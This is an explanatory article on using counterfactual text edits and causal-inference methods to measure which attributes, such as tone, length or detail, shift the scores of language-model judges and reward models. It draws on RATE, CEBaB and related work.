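# Counterfactual text edits for measuring what moves a language-model judge's score

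## What an edited text can show about a judge

A language-model judge is a large language model that scores a text, or picks the better of two, in place of a human reader. A counterfactual edit is a rewrite of an existing text that is meant to change one property, such as politeness, and leave the rest alone. That property is the target attribute, and the original and edited versions form an edit pair. To find out what moves a judge's score, researchers run the judge on both versions, subtract one score from the other, and repeat this over many texts. Researchers developed much of this method on other systems, including classifiers that rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews and models that answer medical questions, so it matters which kind of system a given result came from.

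### Judges and reward models

Some judges score a single response, while others compare responses. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) includes prompts for both. Its scoring prompt has the model rate a response from 0 to 100, considering helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and return one integer without explanation. Its pairwise prompt shows the model two responses to one question, and the model answers A, B or tie. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates comparison with collecting preferences, and scoring with work that needs an absolute level, such as grading against a rubric. Scoring judges are better suited to studying edits because each version of the text gets its own number. A comparing judge returns only a verdict, and an edit can change the probability of that verdict without changing the verdict itself.

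A reward model is a close relative of the scoring judge. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, describe the usual construction: developers take a language model, give it an output that is a single number, and train it on pairs of responses for which human annotators have marked the better one. The training uses the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two rewards into a probability of preference:

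P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

This formula depends only on the gap between the rewards r_a and r_b. If r_a is higher by 1, the chance that annotators prefer a is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Adding 10 to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged. A reward of −5.2 therefore means little until it is compared with another reward for the same prompt, when the formula can convert the difference into a probability.

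*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), the source of much of the method for reward models, notes that developers use these models to train language models, choose the best of several candidate responses, and evaluate finished systems. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same task, although research on the two has stayed mostly separate, and that both are open to spurious correlations. A finding about a reward model may still not hold for a judge, because a judge's score depends on its prompt as well as its weights. When Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, reworded the scoring prompt of one judge, Mistral-Small 3.2, without changing the prompt's meaning, the standard deviation of its scores for research proposals rose from 0.31 to 0.53. An effect measured on a reward model is therefore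 only a reason to test a judge for the same effect.

A judge's score may depend on something other than quality, which matters in practice because a language model trained against a reward model learns to produce more of whatever raises the reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers published evidence that longer responses are slightly too common among the preferred ones in preference datasets, that reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a language model to raise its reward) greatly enlarges this skew, and that controlling for length substantially reorders rankings of models.

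A judge's stated reasons are not enough to establish what moves its score. In Zhang and Yang's experiment, Mistral-Small 3.2 wrote a rationale specific to each proposal, but 93% of its scores for a pool of 300 proposals were identical. The differences between the rationales hardly affected the scores.

### Why comparing existing texts misleads

The obvious test needs no editing. An analyst takes a collection of scored texts, labels each as having the attribute or lacking it, and subtracts one group's average score from the other's. Reber and colleagues call this the naive method. With R for the score, and W = 1 for texts that have the attribute and W = 0 for texts that lack it, the result approaches

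E[R | W = 1] − E[R | W = 0]

as the collection grows, where E stands for an average and the bar means "among texts with".

Suppose a judge gives 8 to every correct answer and 4 to every wrong one, whatever the tone. Suppose also that 80% of the polite answers in the collection are correct, but only 40% of the blunt ones are.

| Tone | Correct answers (score 8) | Wrong answers (score 4) | Average score |
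|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 80% | 20% | 7.2 |
| Blunt | 40% | 60% | 5.6 |

Polite answers score 1.6 points higher because they are more often correct, even though tone has no effect on this judge. Correctness is a confounder here, meaning a property that is correlated with the target attribute and also affects the score. Collecting more answers of the same kind would leave the gap at 1.6.

An analyst who knew which answers were correct could compare polite with blunt answers among the correct ones alone (8 against 8) and among the wrong ones alone (4 against 4), and the gap would vanish. Statistical adjustment does the same for many confounders at once, but it requires measuring each one, and nobody has a complete list of a text's properties. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) formalizes this difficulty in a model where a reader perceives the target attribute and the confounding attributes in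 the same words, and both affect the outcome. Regression or weighting could correct for the confounding attributes if the analyst observed them, but in this model they are hidden.

Controlling for a rough measure of the confounder is not enough either. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates human preferences that depend only on a response's content. In the simulation, a hidden factor, user engagement, drives both content quality and length. A regression of preference on length and a noisy measure of content gives length a weight of about 0.53, although the true value is zero. The noisy measure misses part of content's influence, and the regression assigns that part to length because length rises with content.

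A comparison of existing texts can show the same gap whether the confounding is in the *training* data or the *evaluation* data, but an edit should distinguish the two cases. In the simulation, the fitted regression stands in for a reward model. Confounding in its training data made its output depend on length, so the output rises when someone adds length while holding the content fixed, and an edit should detect this. In the polite and blunt example, the confounding is in the evaluation data and the judge's score doesn't depend on tone, so an edit should find no effect.

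Public evaluation sets do contain correlations of this sort. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built predictors that used only the surface form of paired texts and reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public sets. RewardBench, a dataset for comparing reward models, controls for length by requiring that the preferred response be no longer than the rejected one. This reversed the correlation, so choosing the shorter response is correct for 59.7% of the pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Balancing a dataset by hand can thus replace one confounder with another.

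### The version of the text that does not exist

The analyst wants to know what score the same answer would have received in the other tone. Statisticians express such questions through potential outcomes, which are the outcomes a unit of study would have with and without a treatment. The effect of the treatment is the difference between them. In *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) use the example of a forum where each post carries a female or a male icon and collects likes. Every post has two potential counts of likes, one for each icon, but only the count for the icon it carried is recorded. They call this gap the fundamental problem of causal inference, a name they take from Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986).

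For a judge or a reward model, the treatment is the target attribute. Let X be the prompt, Y(1) a response that has the attribute, Y(0) the same response without it, and R the score. The average effect, as Reber and colleagues define it for reward models, is

E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

To calculate the average effect of an attribute, one subtracts the score of the version without it from the score of the version with it, everything else being equal, and averages the differences over all prompts and responses of interest. Unlike the naive formula, this one subtracts within each text before averaging, so it holds constant correctness, topic and everything else that the two versions share. For the judge in the example, every difference is either 8 − 8 or 4 − 4, so the average effect of tone is correctly zero.

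In a collection of existing texts, only one of Y(1) and Y(0) exists for each answer, because somebody wrote it either politely or bluntly. The edit supplies the other. A judge can then score both versions in separate runs, whereas a patient who has had an operation cannot go back and do without it. Only the second text is missing, so the quality of the estimate depends on how closely the edit approximates it.

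In one example, Reber and colleagues chose a target attribute that should not matter, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel.

1. The original review opens with "My girlfriend" and tells how she brought round a film called The Zombie Chronicles as a joke. It starts with a consonant, so W = 0. The reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, gave it −5.2.
2. The researchers had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rewrite the review to start with a vowel and change nothing else. The new version opens with "An ex-girlfriend" and keeps the rest of the wording, so W = 1.
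3. The reward model gave the new version −5.2 as well.
4. The version with the attribute minus the version without it is −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0.

For this review, the opening vowel made no difference to the reward, as expected. The edit also changed the review to say that a relationship had ended. This is an off-target change, meaning a change to anything besides the target attribute, but it had no visible effect on the reward.

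A single pair is weak evidence about the model, since the difference might be +2 for the next review and −2 for the one after. This is why we average the differences over many pairs and also look at how widely they vary around that average. *CEBaB* (Abraham et al., 2022) averages in the same way over restaurant reviews edited by crowdworkers, but with a sentiment classifier instead of a judge.

Even when an edit looks clean, one can dispute whether the attribute caused the change in score. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every edit changes the wording along with the attribute, and that language models react to changes of wording as such. This objection applies to the edit method generally, so researchers need to compare an edit's effect with that of harmless rewordings before crediting the attribute.

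### Average effects and smallest flips

The phrase "counterfactual explanation" has an older, different meaning. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that a person subject to an automated decision should learn what would have changed it. In their example, an applicant who earned £30,000 was refused a loan but would have got it with an income of £45,000. Ideally, such an explanation gives the smallest change that would have altered the decision. It is meant to help the applicant understand the decision, contest it or do better next time.

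Researchers have applied the idea to text. *iFlip* (2026) describes a counterfactual example as a minimally edited version of the input that changes a model's prediction, and *Macro* (2026) ranks candidate rewrites by whether they flip the predicted label and by how small the edit is. Such a search may change anything in the text to get a flip, whereas a study of average effects fixes the attribute beforehand and measures whatever difference results. A rewrite that leaves the prediction unchanged is useless to someone looking for a flip, but it counts as much as any other in an average effect, and averaging only over the successful flips would overstate the attribute's influence.

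Counting only flipped preferences misses edits that change a response's score without changing which response is preferred, as an example from Jiang and colleagues shows. A reward model preferred one of two responses to a request for advice on school exams. When a language model rewrote the preferred response to be vaguer, its reward fell but stayed above the other response's. When the language model rewrote the original to encourage cheating, its reward fell below the other's, which flipped the preference. In the explanation literature, only the version that encourages cheating counts as a counterfactual; Jiang and colleagues call the vaguer version a semifactual. An average effect includes the size of both drops.

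The distinction is not sharp, since Jiang and colleagues chose fifteen attributes in advance and aggregated the flips over many comparisons to gauge how sensitive a reward model is to each. Reber and colleagues regard that work as complementary to theirs. The word "minimal" adds to the confusion because it is used for two purposes. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which explains a reward model by adding a property to a response or removing it, calls for minimal edits to preserve the unrelated content. In the search for a flip, a small edit matters because it shows how close the decision was to going the other way.

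To measure an average effect, the analyst first defines the attribute and the effect of interest. People or a language model then write the edits. The analyst checks them for unintended changes and corrects for those, for instance by rewriting each text a second time, as RATE does. The judge scores both versions of every text, along with harmless paraphrases for comparison. Finally, the analyst averages the score differences and estimates the uncertainty of the average.

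## Specifying the attribute and the effect to be measured

### The instruction defines the attribute

The judge scores texts that an editor produced by following an instruction, so the wording of that instruction determines which attribute the study measures. Reber and colleagues compare "Rewrite this response to be more helpful" with a longer instruction that also asks for additional relevant information or clarification. An editor given the short instruction might reorder the steps of a recipe or cut a digression, while an editor given the long one has to add material. If the two sets of edits move the score by different amounts, the results don't conflict, because they measure the effects of different treatments.

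Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs*, build this dependence into the effect itself. They wanted to know what anger in a post does to readers' judgments, but nobody observes anger directly. They therefore ask what a particular anger-raising rewrite does. If T is the original text, g(T) the version that a prompted language model returns and Y the outcome, the effect is

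E[Y(g(T)) − Y(T)]

This equals the effect of anger only to the extent that g raises anger and leaves everything else unchanged. Their outcomes were product sales and verdicts on social dilemmas, but the same substitution works when Y is a judge's score.

Comparative words such as "angrier" or "longer" specify the direction of an edit but not its size. Reber and colleagues ask for a "longer" or "shorter" answer, so one rewrite may add a sentence and another may double the text. For length, the analyst can set a numerical target, such as 1.5 times the original word count. Tone has no such unit, so the analyst has to describe both states in words and give examples of each. The editor also needs to see the prompt, because a recipe that helps answer a question about cooking is useless for one about history.

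### Every edit is a compound treatment

A precise instruction still leaves the choice of words open. An editor can make a request polite with "please", with thanks or with an apology, and a judge may react to each differently. Medicine has the same problem. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, use the example of an operation that any of three surgeons might perform. "The effect of surgery" is a single quantity for a patient only if the choice of surgeon makes no difference to the outcome. They call this condition treatment variation irrelevance. For a judge, let y(w, k) be a response in which the attribute has value w and the editor used wording k. The condition is then

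R(x, y(w, k)) = R(x, y(w, k′)) for every prompt x, every response y, both values of w and any two wordings k and k′

VanderWeele and Hernán add that the differences between versions of a treatment can matter for one outcome but not another. Two wordings that get similar scores from one judge may therefore get different scores from another.

An average over "negative sentiment" can mix quite different changes, as two pairs of texts from Reber and colleagues show. They scored both pairs with a reward model called ArmoRM. In one pair, the negative version changed a list of what a criminal justice degree is "able to" do into what it is "unable to" do, and it scored 0.039, compared with 0.107 for the other version. In the second pair, "enjoying" about one cigarette a day became "suffering from" it, and the negative version scored slightly higher, 0.052 against 0.049. Both edits made the sentiment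 negative, but the first also reversed a factual claim.

Yang and colleagues call the bundle of attribute and wording in an edit a compound treatment. The replacement of one string by another is perfectly definite. "The effect of politeness", however, is an ill-defined intervention, because the phrase does not pick out one altered text. They take three remedies from causal inference:

1. Narrow the treatment until its versions no longer differ in any way that matters. The analyst studies "adding 'please' to the request" instead of politeness, as a hospital might study one surgeon at a time. The result is clear but says little about politeness in general.
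2. Vary the wording systematically and show that the effect is stable. If thanks, apologies and "please" all raise the score by a similar amount, there is some reason to credit politeness.
3. Accept the mixture and estimate an average over versions, under conditions that make such an average meaningful. VanderWeele and Hernán point out that this is the relevant number for a patient who can't choose the surgeon.

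Yang and colleagues' comparison with harmless rewordings is a form of the third remedy. They state that it estimates an average over the particular wordings used and does not isolate the attribute behind them. Such an average may change with the mix of wordings. *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011) discusses this problem for treatments like "prevention of obesity", where an estimate from one population has to inform decisions about others. Similarly, an effect averaged over the polite wordings GPT-4o produces may not hold for polite answers that people wrote.

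Researchers disagree about how precisely a treatment must be specified. Hernán (2016), in *Does water kill?*, recommends specifying it until no meaningful vagueness is left. For example, drinking fresh water is generally harmless, but drinking it from a contaminated pump was dangerous. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that this standard would stop epidemiologists from treating states such as obesity as causes, since exercise and liposuction both lower weight but have different consequences. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Judea Pearl likewise holds that causal relations exist independently of any intervention, and that interventions are only a convenient way to investigate them. The dispute matters less for edited texts because the intervention is always on record, so anyone can read the two versions and question whether "politeness" is a fair name for the difference.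 It is sensible to define the attribute by visible features of the text, as the first remedy suggests, and then run at least two wordings of the instruction.

### Attributes that bring others with them

Adding detail to an answer usually makes it longer. Length is then a mediator, meaning a variable through which the treatment acts on the outcome. The analyst has to decide whether to count its contribution. The total effect counts everything that follows from adding detail, including the extra words. The effect at fixed length compares a detailed and a plain version that are equally long. With D for detail, L(1) and L(0) for the lengths that result with and without it, and ℓ for a length that the analyst chooses, the two are

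total effect = E[R(D = 1, L(1)) − R(D = 0, L(0))]

effect at fixed length = E[R(D = 1, ℓ) − R(D = 0, ℓ)]

Take an answer to the question of how to boil an egg.

| Version | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Boil the egg for a while, until it is done the way you like it, and then cool it before you peel it. | 23 |
| Detail added | Boil the egg for a while, until it is done the way you like it (six minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a firm one), and then cool it in iced water before you peel it. | 37 |
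| Detail added, length kept | Boil the egg for six minutes for a soft yolk or ten for a firm one, then cool in iced water before peeling. | 23 |

Suppose a judge gives 1 point for these details and 0.1 points for each additional word of any kind. The second version scores 2.4 points above the original, with 1.4 of those points coming from its 14 extra words, while the third version scores 1 point above the original. An analyst who reported 2.4 as the effect of the details alone would be reporting more than twice the true effect. But 2.4 is the right figure for how much a writer gains by adding details in the ordinary way, which also makes the text longer.

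Moreno-Betancur (2020), in lecture slides on mediation, criticizes effects that set the mediator to the same value for everyone because they rest on an unrealistic intervention. In text the intervention is easy, since an editor can count words, but fixing the length can change other attributes. To make room for the minutes, the third version dropped "for a while" and "until it is done the way you like it", so it is also less vague and more concise than the original. The analyst could instead hold length fixed by padding the plain answer to 37 words and comparing it with the second version, but if the judge penalizes padding, this would overstate the value of detail. Measuring the effect of length separately and subtracting it avoids both problems only if the effects of length and detail add up, as they do for the imaginary judge here.

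### Direction and population

An average effect is an average over some set of texts, and the set can change the answer. Reber and colleagues define two effects besides the overall one:

effect on texts that have the attribute = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) | W = 1]

effect on texts that lack it = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) | W = 0]

The average treatment effect on the treated is the attribute's average effect on the judge's score among texts that already have the attribute. It is estimated by editing those texts to remove the attribute. For texts that lack the attribute, the corresponding quantity is the average treatment effect on the untreated, which is estimated by adding the attribute. Both estimates subtract the score without the attribute from the score with it, so a positive result always means that the attribute raises the score on average.

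The two effects differ when the groups of texts differ in something that changes how the judge responds to the attribute. For example, a judge might add 2 points to correct answers for a confident tone and subtract 1 point from wrong answers for it. If 80% of the confident answers in a collection are correct, the effect on confident texts is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4. If 40% of the hesitant answers are correct, the effect on hesitant texts is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. The overall effect is the average of these two, weighted by each group's share of the collection. For the same judge, it is 1.1 when three quarters of the collection is confident and 0.5 when one quarter is.

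Reber and colleagues also suggest that reward models may be asymmetric because human preferences often are. This reason is weaker for a judge that scores one text at a time, because with perfect edits a given pair yields the same difference whichever version came first. Direction matters in practice because the edits differ. Removing hedges means deleting words that are already there, whereas adding them means deciding which claims to weaken and how.

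The purpose of the study should determine which effect to measure. A developer who fears that writers will raise their scores by removing hedges needs the effect on hesitant texts, while someone who suspects that a ranking already favors confident systems needs the effect on confident texts.

Some texts belong in neither group. When Reber and colleagues had neutral questions rewritten for sentiment, a question about whether someone wanted clothes folded to the same size gained the phrases "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square", although the original had no sentiment to reverse. The researchers look for such cases by hand and use only datasets where the attribute is consistently well defined. The analyst should write down the exclusion rule before seeing any scores, since every exclusion narrows the population the result describes.

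### Editing a text or generating a new one

Instead of editing an answer, an analyst could ask a language model to answer the same question twice, once politely and once bluntly. Reber and colleagues mention work by Butcher (2024) that makes such pairs by adding guidance such as "respond in a kind way" to the prompt. They note that nothing ensures the two answers share their other properties. For example, the kind answer may recommend a different remedy or get a fact wrong.

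Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues, in *CoBe*, a benchmark for text editing, explain the difference with Pearl's ladder of causation. The ladder ranks causal questions in three levels, from what tends to occur together, through what happens under an intervention, to what would have happened in a particular case. Their example is a text reporting that Oswald, acting alone, shot Kennedy. A model that generates a text in which Kennedy died and Oswald did not shoot will conclude that someone else did, which is a first-level answer. A counterfactual edit starts from the reported events, in which nobody else was shooting, removes Oswald's shot, and concludes that Kennedy lived. For a judge study, the corresponding distributions are

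fresh generation: P(Y | X = x, W = 1)

edit of an existing answer y: P(Y(1) | X = x, Y = y, W = 0)

The first describes polite answers to the prompt x in general, while the second describes what this blunt answer y would have been if it were polite, so it keeps y's facts, mistakes and order. Raghavan and colleagues' rule is to hold fixed everything that is not a consequence of the change. Under this rule, an edit that adds detail may lengthen the text but must not correct its spelling.

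Generating new answers under randomly assigned instructions measures the causal effect of telling a model to be polite on the scores of its answers, which is useful to someone choosing a system prompt. It does not show whether the judge rewards politeness, because the instruction may have changed the content too.

A model may not produce the edit it was asked for. In one scenario from the CoBe benchmark, a surgeon sees a fractured femur on a scan and schedules surgery, and the model must rewrite the text as if he had recommended physiotherapy. A valid edit keeps the fracture and makes the recommendation look odd. Claude Opus 4.7 removed the fracture, which made physiotherapy reasonable. Frontier models of that generation averaged 53.94% on the benchmark's 2,377 scenarios. CoBe tests changes to events in a story, which have more consequences to work out than a change of tone. The risk is therefore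 greatest for attributes that involve content, where a model may quietly adjust other facts to suit the edit.

### A specification for "confident tone"

The closest published edit is in the "uncertain" version of MedPerturb, a set of clinical vignettes that Yang and colleagues re-examined. That version adds words such as "maybe", "I think" and "sort of", whereas the specification below removes them. The specification does not add intensifiers such as "definitely", because that is a different treatment and should be studied separately.

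An edit that removes hedges should delete words that express the writer's uncertainty but keep qualifications that are part of the claim. For example, "I think bread goes stale mostly because its starch sort of recrystallizes" becomes "Bread goes stale mostly because its starch recrystallizes". "Mostly" stays because deleting it would change the claim about bread. Deleting hedges also shortens the text slightly, so if the judge favors longer answers, the measured effect of confidence on the score will be slightly lower than the true effect.

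| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Texts | Answers of 50 to 300 words from ELI5, a public collection of long answers to everyday questions. Shuffle them and take the first 200 correct and 200 wrong answers that meet the definition of "hesitant". |
| Correctness | Two readers check the main claim against a reference work. Drop the answer if they disagree. |
| Hesitant (W = 0) | The answer contains at least two expressions of the writer's own doubt, such as "I think", "maybe" or "I'm not sure, but". |
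| Confident (W = 1) | The answer contains no such expression and no new intensifier. |
| Instruction A | "Delete every expression of the writer's own doubt. Repair the grammar where a deletion breaks it. Change nothing else." |
| Instruction B | "Rewrite this answer as if the writer were sure of it. Keep every claim and its qualifications. Add no intensifiers. Change nothing else." |
| Hold fixed | Claims, qualifications such as "mostly" or "in some cases", order, formatting, spelling mistakes. |
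| Length | Measure the total effect and do not pad. Record both word counts, and redo any edit that changes the count by more than 10%. |
| Direction | Hesitant to confident. Give the editor the question and the existing answer, and do not ask for a new answer. |
| Effect | Confident score minus hesitant score, averaged over the hesitant answers. Report correct and wrong answers separately, and instructions A and B separately. |
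| Name of the result | Call it an effect of confident tone only if A and B agree in sign and roughly in size. Otherwise report two treatments. |

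## Having people write the edits, as in CEBaB

People can follow a specification like the one for confident tone with little training, and they notice when a deletion leaves a sentence that makes no sense. CEBaB is a large collection of restaurant reviews that people edited in this way. People also rated every version, so researchers can compare an edit's effect on a model with its effect on human readers, which few other datasets allow.

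### Earlier human-written edits

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to edit negative film reviews to make them positive and positive ones to make them negative. The researchers wanted training data in which sentiment was no longer correlated with irrelevant features such as a film's genre. Each revised review had to fit its new label, stay coherent and contain no unnecessary changes. A revision took about five minutes and paid $0.65. The researchers read every revised review and rejected about 2%. The whole project, which also covered pairs of sentences, involved 713 workers and cost $10,778.14.

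Two workers revised each film review, and they mostly changed different words. Kaushik and colleagues marked the positions where each worker had replaced or inserted something, then divided the number of positions that both had changed by the number that either had changed. This overlap was 25.5% overall, and it fell from 41.6% for the shortest reviews to 16.2% for the longest. Some workers swapped adjectives, some put praise in quotation marks to make it sarcastic, and some raised a rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. So reversing the sentiment is a treatment with many versions, even when all the editors have the same instructions.

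Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, preferred experts to crowdworkers. They recommend that the people who build a dataset make small changes to its test items, usually ones that change the correct answer. For many of the ten datasets they tried, about a person-week produced roughly 1,000 items. They also kept models out of the editing, because editors who see a model's outputs start to favor edits that exploit that model's quirks. The same precaution makes sense for a judge study, where an editor who sees the scores might unintentionally pick wordings that move them. Gardner and colleagues add that such edits can show that a model fails but cannot confirm that it succeeds, since nobody can write every possible edit.

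### Editing, labeling and rating the reviews

Abraham and colleagues started from 2,299 reviews of American restaurants, all written in 2010 on the booking site OpenTable. Just over half of them (1,207) had two stars out of five. Early in 2022, crowdworkers expanded the collection to 15,089 texts in three stages:

1. **Editing.** A worker received a review and a goal for one of four aspects: food, service, ambiance or noise. The goal was to make the aspect positive, make it negative, or hide it so that readers could not tell. The worker was supposed to write the review that would have resulted if only that aspect of the visit had been different. The 183 editors earned $0.25 per text.
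2. **Labeling.** Five workers labeled the aspect as positive, negative or unknown. A label counts as the majority label if at least three of the five chose it.
3. **Rating.** Five workers gave the full text one to five stars. Labelers and raters earned $0.35 for every ten texts.

One review and three of its edits look like this:

| Goal | Text | Median stars |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Food was overpriced and bland, while the waiter was robot like and unfriendly. | 2 |
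| Food positive | Food was cheap and tasty, but the waiter was robot like and unfriendly. | 3 |
| Service positive | Food was overpriced and bland, while the waiter was very friendly. | 2 |
| Service hidden | Food was overpriced and bland | 1 |

The first edit also changed the price, which is not one of the four aspects, so no label records it. In the last edit, removing a complaint lowered the rating from 2 to 1. The rating change in a single pair rated by five people can easily be in the wrong direction.

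Abraham and colleagues count two texts as an edit pair if they come from the same original and their majority labels differ on only one aspect. Both texts may be edits, so a version with friendly service and one with rude service form a pair even if the original did not mention service. There are 898 negative-to-positive pairs for food, 851 for service, 947 for ambiance and 1,145 for noise.

At these rates, the 12,790 edits cost about $3,200 and the star ratings almost as much, about $2,600, not counting the aspect labels or any fees. Those texts are very short, whereas the 400 answers in the confident-tone specification are closer in length to the film reviews. Editing each answer under two instructions makes 800 edits, which at five minutes and $0.65 each would take about 67 hours and cost $520, though the pay rate dates from 2019.

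### What the edits changed

Abraham and colleagues report that 99% of the edits received a majority label that matched the goal, but the released data fit this figure poorly. In a simplified copy of the training data on Hugging Face, the first 16 reviews have 83 edits, and 15 of those lack the intended label. Eight of the 15 were attempts to hide an aspect. In one, the worker deleted the details about the food but kept the statement that the writer was disappointed with the meal, and readers still labeled the food as negative. These reviews are not a random sample, but 15 failures would be very unlikely if the true failure rate were 1%. The 99% may instead be the share of aspect labels with any majority, since only 667 of the dataset's 46,653 aspect labels (1.4%) have none.

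Abraham and colleagues measured how much the workers had rewritten by calculating the edit distance between each original and its edited version. This is the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. The distances peak near 0.28 and 0.77, so many edits replaced or removed most of a review. Hiding an aspect can mean deleting half the words because the reviews are so short.

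An edit with a small distance can still change more than the aspect it targets. Two versions of one review read "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" They differ in 3 of 37 characters, a distance of 0.08, yet the majority rating rises from one star to five. CEBaB classifies the pair as changing ambiance from negative to unknown, although the edit reversed the writer's opinion of the whole visit.

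The rule that only one label may differ should exclude pairs like this, but the labels of the other aspects seem to be copies. In the full rows on Hugging Face, which include anonymous worker numbers, an aspect that an edit did not target has the same five labels from the same five workers as in the original. Two workers edited one review, the first to hide the ambiance and the second to hide the noise, and both wrote "Will not eat there anymore. Very disappointed." The first edit is still labeled "negative" for noise and the second for ambiance, although the text mentions neither. The rule therefore confirms that the label of the target aspect changed, but it cannot detect an edit that also changed another aspect.

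An edit that misses its target can also distort the results for a different aspect. In the data on Hugging Face, one five-star review praises a restaurant's service and its "solid" food, and says the writer looks forward to returning. A worker asked to make the ambiance negative changed the review to say the writer does *not* look forward to returning. This lowered the rating to three stars, but readers still labeled the ambiance as unknown. Another worker changed the food from "solid" to "mediocre", which also lowered the rating to three stars. The labels of these two edits differ only for food, so they count as an edit pair, and comparing them gives food no effect on the rating. Comparing the "mediocre" version with the original gives an effect of two stars.

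Some differences in labels come from the labelers rather than the text. One supposed edit is identical to its original, but most of its labelers chose "unknown" for service, while four of the original's five labelers chose "negative".

Abraham and colleagues examined how much editors varied in 176 cases where two workers had edited the same review toward the same goal. In most cases, the majority ratings of the two versions differed by at most one star. They conclude that the editing adds some noise but has no major impact on the final rating. For a single pair, though, one star is as large as the average effect of service. Averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces this noise, but it doesn't remove the effect of an unintended change that most editors make, such as changing the review's overall verdict along with its opinion of the food.

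### Effects on a classifier and on people

Abraham and colleagues call their target attributes concepts. Let f be the classifier, x a review in which concept C has the value c, and u the circumstances that led to the review, meaning everything about the diner and the visit. The individual causal concept effect of changing C to c′ is

ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u] − f(x)

The notation do(C = c′) means that someone sets the concept to c′, as opposed to picking out cases where it already had that value. The first term is an average over all the reviews that might have come out of the same visit with, say, better service. Nobody can collect those reviews, so one human edit x′ stands in for them:

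estimated ICaCE = f(x′) − f(x)

The causal concept effect is the average of these differences over the n edit pairs for a given change:

estimated CaCE = (1/n) Σ [f(x′ᵢ) − f(xᵢ)]

This is the same calculation as for the average effect of an attribute on a judge. It also gives the average effect on people, in the same units, if f(x) is the star rating that a majority of the five raters gave.

Abraham and colleagues calculated both effects. The classifier was BERT, a small language model that they had trained to predict the star ratings, and they used the number of stars it considered most probable. These are the average changes when an aspect goes from negative to positive:

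| Aspect | People | BERT | BERT minus people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 | +0.06 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 | +0.44 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 | +0.34 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 | +0.03 |

Good service ought to raise a rating, so BERT's effect of 1.42 stars for service is hard to interpret without comparing it to the human effect. BERT reacts about as strongly as people to food and noise, but it overreacts to service by 45% and to ambiance by 37%. Abraham and colleagues describe BERT's effects as well aligned with the human ones, which is true of their ranking. The BERT figures varied by only 0.01 to 0.04 between five training runs, but that variation doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of reviews.

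Whether BERT overreacts depends on which pairs go into the average. Abraham and colleagues also report the effects of changes to and from "unknown". In people's ratings, changing service from negative to unknown adds 0.91 stars and changing it from unknown to positive adds 0.53, for a total of 1.44. Changing it directly from negative to positive adds only 0.98. The two figures would be equal if all these averages covered the same reviews, so they must cover different reviews, or different versions of them. BERT's total for the same two steps is 1.34, slightly less than the human total. For ambiance, the totals are 1.41 for people and 1.29 for BERT.

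A judge study can avoid this problem by having people rate exactly the pairs that the judge scores. With R for the judge's score and H for the average human score, the quantity to report is

excess reaction = (1/n) Σ {[R(x′ᵢ) − R(xᵢ)] − [H(x′ᵢ) − H(xᵢ)]}

The human raters need the same scale and grading instructions as the judge, since otherwise a difference in units would look like a difference in reaction. If the scales differ, the ratios between the effects of different attributes are still comparable. The effect of service is 0.53 times the effect of food for people, and 0.75 times for BERT. It is also better to give the two versions of a text to different raters, because someone who sees both can guess what the study is about.

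Suppose removing hedges raises a judge's score by 6 points out of 100 and human graders' scores by 2. The judge's excess reaction is 4 points. Whether the other 2 points are acceptable depends on what the judge is for. If it is meant to predict how much readers will like an answer, it should react to tone as readers do. If it is meant to grade correctness, tone should have no effect, and the human graders are biased too. Human ratings are a more natural standard for edits that change the content. For example, when an edit makes an answer claim more than its evidence supports, people's labels can show whether the score should fall.

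### Matching with a real review

Matching avoids the cost of editing. To estimate what better service would do for a review with bland food and a rude waiter, the analyst finds another real review with bland food and good service, and subtracts:

matching estimate = f(x_match) − f(x)

Here x_match is an original review by a different diner that has the aspect labels the edited text was supposed to have. Abraham and colleagues used a classifier to predict those labels, and they included matching as a simple baseline when they compared six published methods for explaining how a concept affects a model. They treated the differences f(x′) − f(x) from the human edits as the correct answers and measured each method's error as the distance between its estimates and those differences. In this comparison, f gives a probability for each number of stars, so an effect is a list of five changes with a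 direction and a size.

| Method (BERT, lower is better) | Error in direction | Error in size | Error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Difference between group averages | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

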